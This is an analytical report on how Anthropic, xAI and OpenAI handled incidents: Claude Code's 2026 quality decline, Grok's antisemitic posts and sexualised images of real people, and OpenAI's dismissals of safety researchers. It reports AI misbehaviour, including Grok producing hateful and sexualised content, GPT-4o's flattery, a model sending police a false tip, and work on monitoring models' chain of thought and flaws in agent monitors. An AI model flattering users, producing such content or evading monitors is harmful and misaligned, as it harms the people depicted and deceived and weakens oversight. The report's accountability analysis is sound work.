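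Many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude because it was short of computing power. The company told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*), but it has consistently denied degrading its models to cope. Nothing public contradicts the denial, but it is narrower than it seems, because Anthropic knowingly chose a default setting that made the models think less without altering the models themselves.

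The postmortem may also be incomplete. Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to February, before any of the three changes. Cherny had told her that on 9 February Anthropic began letting Claude decide how long to think, and that this would have affected her measurements. The postmortem doesn't discuss that change.

### The promised repairs

After the 2025 bugs Anthropic made three general promises as well as fixing the bugs themselves.

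| 2025 repair | What happened in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the three bugs and check for stray characters | No known return of any of them | Held, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Make quality tests more sensitive | They missed the reasoning bug and, at first, the harm from the word limits | Failed |
| Run quality tests continuously on the live system | The faults were in Claude Code, not in the servers that run the models | Did not apply as worded |
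| Build better tools for tracing users' complaints | Anthropic was investigating by early March but fixed nothing until April | Mostly failed |

None of these promises covered the lower effort setting. Anthropic's tests had detected the loss of intelligence and managers accepted it, so better tests would not have prevented that bad decision.

The promise about the live system may even have helped, since Anthropic wrote that it could immediately confirm the servers were working properly, which it couldn't have done in August 2025. But the same weakness remained elsewhere. The company hadn't tested the live servers closely enough in 2025, and in 2026 many of its staff weren't using the version of Claude Code that customers had. Two unrelated experiments also hid the reasoning bug from them. Hearn's unit tests might not have caught it either, because it got past Anthropic's unit tests, several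 other kinds of automated test, and reviews by people and AI.

All three changes in 2026 were meant to save time or tokens, and the 2025 bug in how Claude chose words also came from a time-saving shortcut. Anthropic may have a habit of making Claude faster or cheaper before it can measure the damage.

### Learning, or explaining well

Read generously, the postmortems show that Anthropic learns from its mistakes. It admitted embarrassing facts that outsiders could not have established, such as the 30% figure and its finding that medium effort made Claude less intelligent. It also got faster in some ways. In 2025 it took about three weeks to start investigating, but in early March 2026 it was already looking into complaints. It fixed the misrouting in 30 days and the later reasoning bug in 15.

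The other reading is that Anthropic explains its faults well but detects them late. Users noticed first both times, and Anthropic gave the same excuse about normal variation in feedback in both postmortems. It also became slower to disclose faults after fixing them. It told customers about the misrouting roughly five days after the fix, and about the reasoning bug 13 days after. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out in LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. He argued that while a fault is still going on, developers most need to hear that the company is investigating, even if it doesn't know the cause.

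The second reading fits better, because the fixes that failed were the ones meant to speed up detection. But Anthropic does seem to learn from specific causes. After the 2026 faults, it promised to have more staff use the public version, run broader tests on every change to the system prompt, and release risky changes gradually. These measures directly address the 2026 causes, as the 2025 fixes did the 2025 bugs. They would help against a new kind of fault only if the broader tests happened to measure it.

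It is too early to say whether the new repairs have held. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, notes that within a week of the release of Claude Opus 5 in July, users complained that it rewrote large sections of code to fix small bugs. Those complaints were about a new model, though, not a decline in an existing one. Maier also argues that customers can't check the quality of a model that runs on the seller's servers, so they will probably depend on Anthropic to report it.

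### Answers to the eight questions

| Question | August–September 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who detected it? | Users | Users |
| 2. How long from first internal signal to containment? | About a month for the misrouting | About five weeks for the effort setting |
| 3. Who could stop it, and did they? | Engineers withdrew the faulty changes | Anthropic defended the effort setting, then reversed it |
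| 4. When did the lab tell those affected? | From late August | It announced the effort setting in March and the other faults on 23 April |
| 5. When did it tell the public? | At the same time | At the same time |
| 6. Did the first account survive? | Partly; the problem was larger than it first suggested | No; the "sweet spot" became "the wrong tradeoff" |
| 7. What access did outside reviewers get? | No known review | No known review |
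| 8. Did the repair hold? | The specific fixes did; the general ones mostly didn't | Unclear |

### What carries over to a safety crisis

These incidents are weak evidence about Anthropic's candour in a crisis because its disclosures were largely forced, though it chose how much detail to give. It also had good commercial reasons to repair the faults. Restoring Claude's effort level to high used computing power that Anthropic was short of, but leaving it at medium was driving customers to OpenAI.

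Anthropic's slowness in detecting the problem is more relevant. A small product change could weaken a safeguard just as one weakened Claude's coding, and users might not complain. If Claude started helping someone write malware, that person would have no reason to report it. OpenAI's tests similarly missed GPT-4o's flattery, which nobody had measured, and users reported the problem there too.

Labs test for dangerous abilities separately, and probably more carefully than they test a system prompt line about word counts. BP's refineries show that a company can control one risk well and another badly, so a lab that is slow to notice bad code may not be slow to notice dangerous behaviour. But Anthropic was also slow to detect the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police, which was a safety failure. A regulator could reasonably ask the company to show that it runs its safety tests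 on the version of Claude that customers use, and repeats them after every change to the system prompt.

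## xAI's repeated failures with Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed badly in public four times between February 2025 and January 2026. xAI stopped the first three failures within about a day of users noticing them. The fourth was the worst, because Grok was making sexualised images of real people, including children, and xAI took 16 days to block this on X, Musk's social network. Usually, the product was loosely restricted and users found the harm before xAI acted on it. Future failures may well happen in similar circumstances, but the record is a poor guide to which part of Grok will fail next.

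Grok answers people publicly on X, so its mistakes are easier to spot than those of a chatbot used in private. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, as Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

### Two unapproved edits

In February 2025, X users found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. According to Fortune (2025), he said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

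Users could find the line because xAI made its prompts public. Babuschkin said this was deliberate, according to Latin Times, because people should be able to see what xAI asks of Grok. The openness worked in this case, but his explanation that a new employee made the change is less convincing. If xAI let one new employee change what Grok tells the public, its approval process was flawed, whatever that employee's previous job. When Anthropic leaked its source code a year later, Boris Cherny blamed the process and refused to blame an individual.

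On 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours in reply to unrelated questions, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI published an explanation on 16 May, blaming an "unauthorized modification" made to the prompt early on 14 May. The edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. xAI did not say who had made it. The company also blamed the edit when Grok then questioned how many Jews died in the Holocaust, according to the congressional *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025).

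This was close to a recurrence of the February failure, though by May xAI had a review process and whoever made the edit got round it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the repairs that xAI then promised:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review.
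- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Users objected to the new prompt, particularly to an instruction to assume that the media are biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported their complaints on the morning of 8 July in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*.

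xAI released a faulty update to Grok at around 11 p.m. California time on 7 July, and it ran for 16 hours. Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic comments until xAI paused the chatbot's replies.

xAI and Musk gave three explanations within a few days. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put part of the blame on the people prompting it. xAI's own investigation blamed a code change that had brought back old instructions and altered how Grok interpreted users' posts. The company said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it published the new prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Then on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative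 reported. He meant the underlying model, which he promised to improve in the next version.

All three explanations could be partly true, but they require different fixes. Deleting old code doesn't remove bad material from a model's training data. None of the three included xAI's decision to make Grok more politically incorrect as a cause, although xAI had announced that change in its published prompt a few days earlier.

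### Whether the promised repairs worked

xAI did publish its prompts, as The Decoder confirmed in May. They would probably not have revealed the fault behind the July posts, because the old instructions came in through other code. But they did give two warnings. One was the line about political incorrectness. The other came before the image crisis, when xAI's published prompt materials told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage, according to the lawsuit that Virginia filed in November 2026. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders raise an alarm, but it doesn't oblige anyone at xAI to respond.

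The checks on unapproved edits may have worked, since no third case is publicly known. They were no use against the later failures because, as far as outsiders know, xAI had approved both the July line and the loose rules on images.

It is unclear whether xAI ever set up the monitoring team. The July update went live late at night, when a round-the-clock team is most useful, yet it stayed live for 16 hours. Keeping one person on duty all week takes at least four full-time staff (168 hours ÷ 40). Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that, according to internal documents, Grok's whole safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. xAI might have used other staff or contractors to watch Grok's answers, but if so, they responded too slowly in July.

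Better monitoring would have made little difference to the image crisis, because xAI knew about the problem almost from the start.

### Sexualised images of real people

Newswav reported that X released a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter real photographs with Grok. People used it to digitally undress women and children and put them in sexual poses.

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. About 65% of the sample was sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports CCDH's estimate that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days (190 a minute), including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

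The estimate for children is much less certain than the total because it implies that researchers found only about 100 such images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age. The CCDH also did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million images may therefore not have harmed any real person.

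Other counts also suggest that Grok produced sexualised images on a large scale. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that The New York Times found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. Computer Weekly reported that more than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

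xAI and X responded in stages:

- **Start of January:** X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported.
- **9 January:** X restricted the feature to paying users.
- **14 January:** xAI said that Grok would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing on X, Delouya reported in *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*.
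- **14 July:** xAI sued a user who, it alleged, had made child sexual abuse material with Grok. Maruf, in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, calls this one of the first such suits by a technology company.

The warning at the start of January shows that X knew about the danger roughly two weeks before it blocked the edits, yet it kept the feature running for paying customers in the meantime. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that limiting it to them "simply made that generation profitable", although payment details also make users easier to trace, which might deter some of them.

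The block on 14 January was also incomplete. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) described X's promise as applying where undressing people is illegal, and Engadget reported that the separate Grok app was still undressing people. Virginia calls X's January statements "false, deceptive or misleading", partly for that reason. The promise that Delouya reports may have been literally true, since it covered only X, but it did not protect women whose pictures were altered in the app.

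In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the Grok platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Reuters found Grok would sexualise pictures of people even when told they had not consented. The article doesn't give the date of the tests.

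### What regulators did

Malaysia and Indonesia acted most forcefully, announcing temporary bans on Grok in January. Regulators elsewhere opened investigations, and eleven months later neither the UK nor the EU had reached a finding.

The UK media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on the 12th. X introduced one restriction four days after the contact and another two days after the investigation opened, which suggests that official pressure helped. On 3 February the data protection regulator began its own inquiry, and Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the making of illegal images in the standalone Grok app. This is because the Online Safety Act mostly covers content that users share with each other or find through search, and pictures that a chatbot makes for one person usually fall outside it. xAI's block in January therefore covered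 X, where Ofcom had the most power and where everyone could see the images. The public record doesn't show which of these mattered more to xAI.

In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. X had fixed a separate fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the company made the changes immediately after the regulator raised the problem. Ofcom promised another update by the end of the year. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

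The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December. The main law it is applying, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services each year. Vergnolle found that X had published three of these assessments without covering Grok in any of them, and that in one X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The assessments are stronger evidence about X than most of the lawsuits provide, because X wrote them. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect on 2 December 2026.

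In January, more than 30 US attorneys general wrote to xAI. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the DC Attorney General's office, lists their demands that xAI make Grok incapable of producing such images, delete the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people on X control whether Grok can edit their content. xAI has clearly taken some action against such users, but the reports by IBTimes UK and Reuters suggest that it had not fully met the first two demands.

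California separately ordered xAI to stop and gave it five days to describe its fixes, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. Baltimore sued xAI in March, Stempel (2026) reported in *Baltimore sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok sexual 'deepfakes'*. Virginia and Oregon followed on 23 November, and New Mexico on 1 December.

These suits contain less new evidence than their number suggests, since Virginia's and Oregon's draw heavily on news reports. New Mexico's goes further, according to *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026). It alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok was prone to making such images, sometimes unprompted, and that managers dismissed the warnings. No court has tested these allegations. If internal messages confirm them,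 xAI's failure would resemble OpenAI's with GPT-4o, where leaders overruled staff who had seen the problem, though the harm from Grok was more obvious.

### The case for correcting mistakes in public

xAI sells Grok as a chatbot that answers questions others refuse. Some people want that, and a cautious chatbot has costs too, because it turns away reasonable requests. A company with such a product will make more visible mistakes, so it needs to correct them quickly. xAI made part of this argument during the July episode. Grok's account posted that, thanks to millions of users on X, the company could "quickly identify and update the model", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported.

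The record partly supports this for Grok's text. xAI stopped the antisemitic posts in 16 hours, while OpenAI took three days to start a full rollback of its flattering update and Anthropic took 30 days to fix its misrouted requests. The comparison favours xAI because praise of Hitler is easier to recognise than flattery or slightly worse code. Even so, public posts and open prompts did shorten Grok's first three failures.

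The argument fails for the images because a company can delete a false claim and post a correction, but it can't retrieve a fake nude picture of a child that strangers have already saved. Public correction also works only if the public sees the mistake, which may be why the app, where people make images privately, stayed a problem for longer. Wanting a less restricted chatbot also can't excuse the failures of February and May 2025, when xAI's staff were restricting or dictating what Grok said.

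xAI's defence over the images is that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok, and that it suspends accounts and notifies the police. The people who typed the requests do deserve much of the blame, and some of them committed serious crimes. But xAI had released an editing tool with few limits to everyone on X, so they hardly needed to find a way round anything.

### Answers to the eight questions

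| Question | February 2025 | May 2025 | July 2025 | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who detected it? | Users | Users | Probably users | Users and researchers |
| 2. How long from first internal signal to containment? | Probably hours | Probably hours | At most 16 hours | About two weeks on X; longer in the app |
| 3. Who could stop it, and did they? | xAI removed the line | xAI reversed the edit | xAI paused Grok's replies | X kept the feature for paying users, then limited it |
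| 4. When did the lab tell those affected? | When users complained | Within two days | Same day | Unknown for the people shown |
| 5. When did it tell the public? | When users complained | Within two days | Same day | Early January, in a warning to users |
| 6. Did the first account survive? | Yes, so far | Outsiders can't check | No; the explanation changed | Disputed in court |
| 7. What access did outside reviewers get? | No known review | No known review | No known review | Ofcom has legally demanded information |
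| 8. Did the repair hold? | No | Yes for unapproved edits, as far as outsiders know | No known return of the code fault | Not fully |

### What the series predicts

The unapproved edit was the only fault that clearly came back. It happened again within three months of a fix that seems to have consisted of deleting one line, but has not visibly recurred since xAI tightened its checks. Like Anthropic, xAI seems able to fix a specific cause once it tries. Grok never completely stopped making the images, so that problem is better described as partly fixed than as a recurrence.

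The conditions behind the failures have changed less. xAI chose loose rules for Grok in July and again in December, and both times it relied on the public to discover the consequences. It has blamed an employee, an unauthorised edit, old code, training data and users, but never its own policy. Research on airlines suggests that having different kinds of accidents should push a company to look for a deeper cause, which xAI has not publicly done. Virginia claims that the cause was commercial and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". That claim fits the images fairly well, but it can't explain the February edit, which protected Musk's reputation but harmed Grok's.

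Grok's visibility exaggerates the contrast with other labs. A company whose chatbot posts in public will always appear to fail more often, while ChatGPT's conversations with delusional users went on for months because no outsider could read them. But visibility can't explain why X kept the image feature available to paying users after it knew of the harm.

The next failure will therefore probably come from a new feature or a rule change and be noticed first by users. xAI will probably fix it quickly if the fix costs little, as it did with Grok's text output, and more slowly if people are paying for the feature, although that last prediction rests on a single case. xAI is less likely to catch harms that nobody posts about, such as help with planning an attack in a private chat, because it would have to rely on its own monitoring, the promised fix with the least evidence behind it.

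## OpenAI's disputes with departing and dismissed staff

OpenAI dismissed two researchers in April 2024 and three more around 1 October 2026, both times over confidential information. Four of the five say the company punished them at least partly for their safety work. OpenAI denies this, and neither side has published the evidence that would settle the matter.

OpenAI's conduct in 2024 predicted fairly well who would get into trouble in 2026, but not what they could say afterwards. The company had dropped the exit terms that once kept former staff quiet, and the three researchers criticised it publicly within days. But if their account is right, OpenAI still hadn't made clear what its safety staff could share with outsiders.

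### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks after an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves, and Izmailov worked on AI reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Silicon UK noted at the time of the dismissals that it was unclear what the company thought the two researchers had leaked.

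Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June, which Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarised in *OpenAI #8*. After a major security incident, Aschenbrenner had shared with the board his memo on the threat from spies, especially Chinese ones. He said the human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Before dismissing him, the company questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty.

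OpenAI's official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a different document, a set of brainstorming notes on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers about six months earlier. OpenAI considered this a leak. He replied that he had removed the sensitive parts and that colleagues often asked outsiders for comments in this way. *OpenAI #8* also reports his most damaging claim, that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him rather than just warning him because of the security memo.

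OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure. This contradicts his account but does not address its details. A written warning from human resources would be on record, but OpenAI has never said publicly whether it issued one. If it did, OpenAI would deserve less credit for telling its board about the 2023 intrusion, because it would have punished an employee for telling the same board that security was still weak.

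### The exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which made up much of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

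Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a threat to do so and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published some of the documents, including a letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, telling departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their equity. The founding documents of the company that held employees' equity, which Altman had signed on 10 April 2023, gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel the equity or block its sale.

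The threat was in papers bearing Altman's name for more than a year, and at least one of his senior executives had stated it plainly to departing staff. His signature doesn't prove that he lied, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Altman said that OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it only had to be believable to keep people quiet.

OpenAI dropped the terms within about a week of Vox's first report. It wrote to former employees to release them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them, and to say that it would not cancel their vested equity. The response was quick but forced, as Anthropic's admission of its leaks was, because Vox had the documents.

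The release did not allow anyone to reveal confidential information. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from warning the public about risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for giving few details of what had gone wrong. This is partly unfair, because the agreements presumably covered those details. The signatories asked AI companies not to retaliate against staff who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed, an issue that arose again in 2026.

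In July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC rewards for useful tips. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected the right to make them.

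That October the company published its Raising Concerns Policy. It bans retaliation against employees who raise concerns in good faith, gives them an anonymous hotline, and confirms that they can go to government agencies. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven AI companies that had published its whistleblowing policy in full. The Institute added that OpenAI did so only after the press exposed its exit terms.

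### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on AI safety at OpenAI and had helped write a 2025 paper on reading models' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People and automated monitors can check it for signs that the model is cheating or planning harm. The paper argued that these checks were a useful but fragile safeguard, because future models might stop reasoning in readable text.

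On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a design that made its reasoning harder to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The company suspected them of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

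Greenblatt's two roles made this a difficult case. He had publicly urged AI companies not to adopt designs like Astra's. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*, he was also helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack because METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in, had hired him to speed up its analysis of the agents' logs. Korbak was METR's technical contact inside OpenAI, so he had a good reason to message Greenblatt, but OpenAI also had good reason to care what the messages contained.

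OpenAI announced a single ground for all three dismissals, but each researcher describes a different accusation.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's account of the meeting, in which the head of safety said the company no longer trusted him and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

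Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to make their models harder to monitor. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any. Punto Informatico reports that he shared a proposal with Greenblatt after OpenAI approved this and he removed the confidential parts.

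Wang says her case was unrelated to METR. OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed it, although she had asked them to when she no longer needed it. She says that the executive's messages were mixed in with her own, that she opened a sensitive one by mistake, and that she told the executive within minutes.

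Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out these accounts in a joint letter, published on 8 October and addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny that they were the source of the article on Astra. They argue that they had no reason to leak the information because the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They asked OpenAI to give outside auditors the access it had promised in September, to keep its models monitorable, and to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups.

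OpenAI replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company denied dismissing them for raising concerns. It also circulated a memo in which an unnamed research leader praised their work and agreed with their recommendations.

### What neither side has shown

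OpenAI has not publicly identified the information that the researchers mishandled, the policy they broke or any harm that followed. It could name the policy without revealing the information. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had violated and how it protects staff who raise concerns. Employers often say little about dismissals, partly to protect the people involved, but that reason is weak here because OpenAI had already accused these three of a "pattern of misconduct".

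OpenAI has also expanded its explanation for the dismissals. On 1 October it said that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information. A week later it told reporters that they had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond contact with an outside evaluator. On 22 October the Journal reported that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, which OpenAI considered an unapproved app. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that the company said this was "not the sole reason" for the dismissals. These statements don't contradict one another, and an employer may reveal its case gradually, but outsiders have had no evidence to check them against.

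The researchers haven't proved their case either. Their letter does not mention Signal, and if they set their messages to disappear, they may no longer be able to show what they said. When an employee discusses a sensitive investigation in disappearing messages on a private phone, the company cannot confirm that he kept its secrets. Greenblatt, who now works for METR, denies receiving sensitive information from Korbak or Balesni and denies giving any to The Information. He knows firsthand whether he did, but he also has an obvious interest in denying it.

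Both sides may be telling the truth about Korbak. The researchers wrote in their letter that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, Korbak could have followed his team's custom and still broken a written rule, or one that OpenAI wrote later. A dated copy of the policy would do much to settle this.

Wang's account should be the easiest to confirm, because her requests to the IT department and her message to the executive ought to have left timestamped records in OpenAI's systems. If those records match her account, dismissing her looks very harsh, unless she did something else that OpenAI hasn't mentioned.

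OpenAI had a serious reason to worry about secrets that autumn. In October it disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and Free Press Journal mentions the arrest of a Saudi engineer at the company over the alleged bugging. Finding such a device would naturally make a company less tolerant of private chats between staff and outsiders. This fits the theory of threat rigidity, but it would also fit staff simply breaking the rules at a bad time.

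### What happened next

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Wang told her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. The researchers say the dismissals have frightened the remaining staff. Outsiders can't measure this, because frightened employees are the least likely to talk. As in Edmondson's hospitals, a fall in the number of concerns staff raise could mean either fewer problems or more fear.

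OpenAI can't have dismissed people merely for agreeing with Wang in public, as the simplest version of their claim suggests, or it would have lost far more than three. In July, 394 of its employees signed a public petition for labs to slow the most advanced AI development, and the petition used "pacing", a term Wang had coined. Only a few employees worked closely with outside evaluators, though, and that may have been riskier than signing a petition.

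METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals, but by late October it had reported vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had tested the system that summer. OpenAI told METR it had patched the ones affecting live systems, and METR said it had not checked this.

Whether reviewers keep their access is a better test of OpenAI's motives than anything it says about the three researchers. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI said on 9 October that the promise stood. Two weeks later it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and had given no date, which is not very slow for contracts of this kind. A reviewer with an employee's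 access to OpenAI's systems could do more than the lost contact with Korbak allowed. But the contracts need to specify whom reviewers can talk to, because access to documents is less useful if staff are afraid to explain them.

### Anthropic's terms

Some of Anthropic's severance agreements also stopped former staff from criticising it, as Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged on the forum LessWrong in July 2024. He wrote that these terms conflicted with the company's mission, that it had begun removing them in June, and that it would not enforce old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Like OpenAI, Anthropic made the change after outsiders had taken an interest, and the reporting on OpenAI probably deserves most of the credit for both changes. But there is no public sign that Anthropic threatened to take away equity people had already earned, which was the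 worst feature of OpenAI's terms.

In October 2024 Anthropic added commitments to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly issued dire warnings about AI, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. It is mildly reassuring that he was free to speak, but much of his alarm was about a rival's failure, and Anthropic had not accused him of leaking anything. The public record contains no close equivalent at Anthropic to the dismissals at OpenAI, so it can't show which company treats its critics better.

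### Whether 2024 predicted 2026

OpenAI again dismissed safety researchers for sharing information with outsiders, as the events of 2024 might have led someone to predict. It does not seem to have made complaining expensive for them, though the same events might have suggested it would. Korbak, Balesni and Wang attacked the company by name about a week after losing their jobs. Under the old terms, they would have been risking their vested equity.

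The correct prediction is weaker evidence than it seems. Large companies regularly dismiss people over leaks, and safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they would break confidentiality rules more often even at a company that treated them fairly. They need to be compared with OpenAI staff who shared similar information for other reasons, such as recruiting or sales, but nobody outside the company knows what happened to those staff.

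Early in 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company accused her of sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Her case doesn't necessarily strengthen the evidence of a pattern, because the accusation was entirely different from those in the other cases and the public can't judge it.

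Aschenbrenner and Balesni both said that they had removed sensitive material before sharing a document, and they and Korbak said that this kind of contact was normal at OpenAI. People accused of leaking often say such things, but OpenAI had two and a half years after Aschenbrenner's dismissal to write a rule so clear that nobody could make this defence. If it wrote one, it can show it. Otherwise, it left its safety staff to guess what was allowed.

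OpenAI also seems to have remained poor at acting on staff warnings. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed executives to say that security around its models was inadequate. The executives ignored the warning and said tests had to move quickly to meet release dates, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Former employees gave a similar account after the discovery of the recording device. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

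By October 2026 OpenAI had several safeguards that it had lacked when it dismissed Aschenbrenner, and they worked unevenly:

- **Fairer exit terms.** These seem to have worked, since the researchers could speak.
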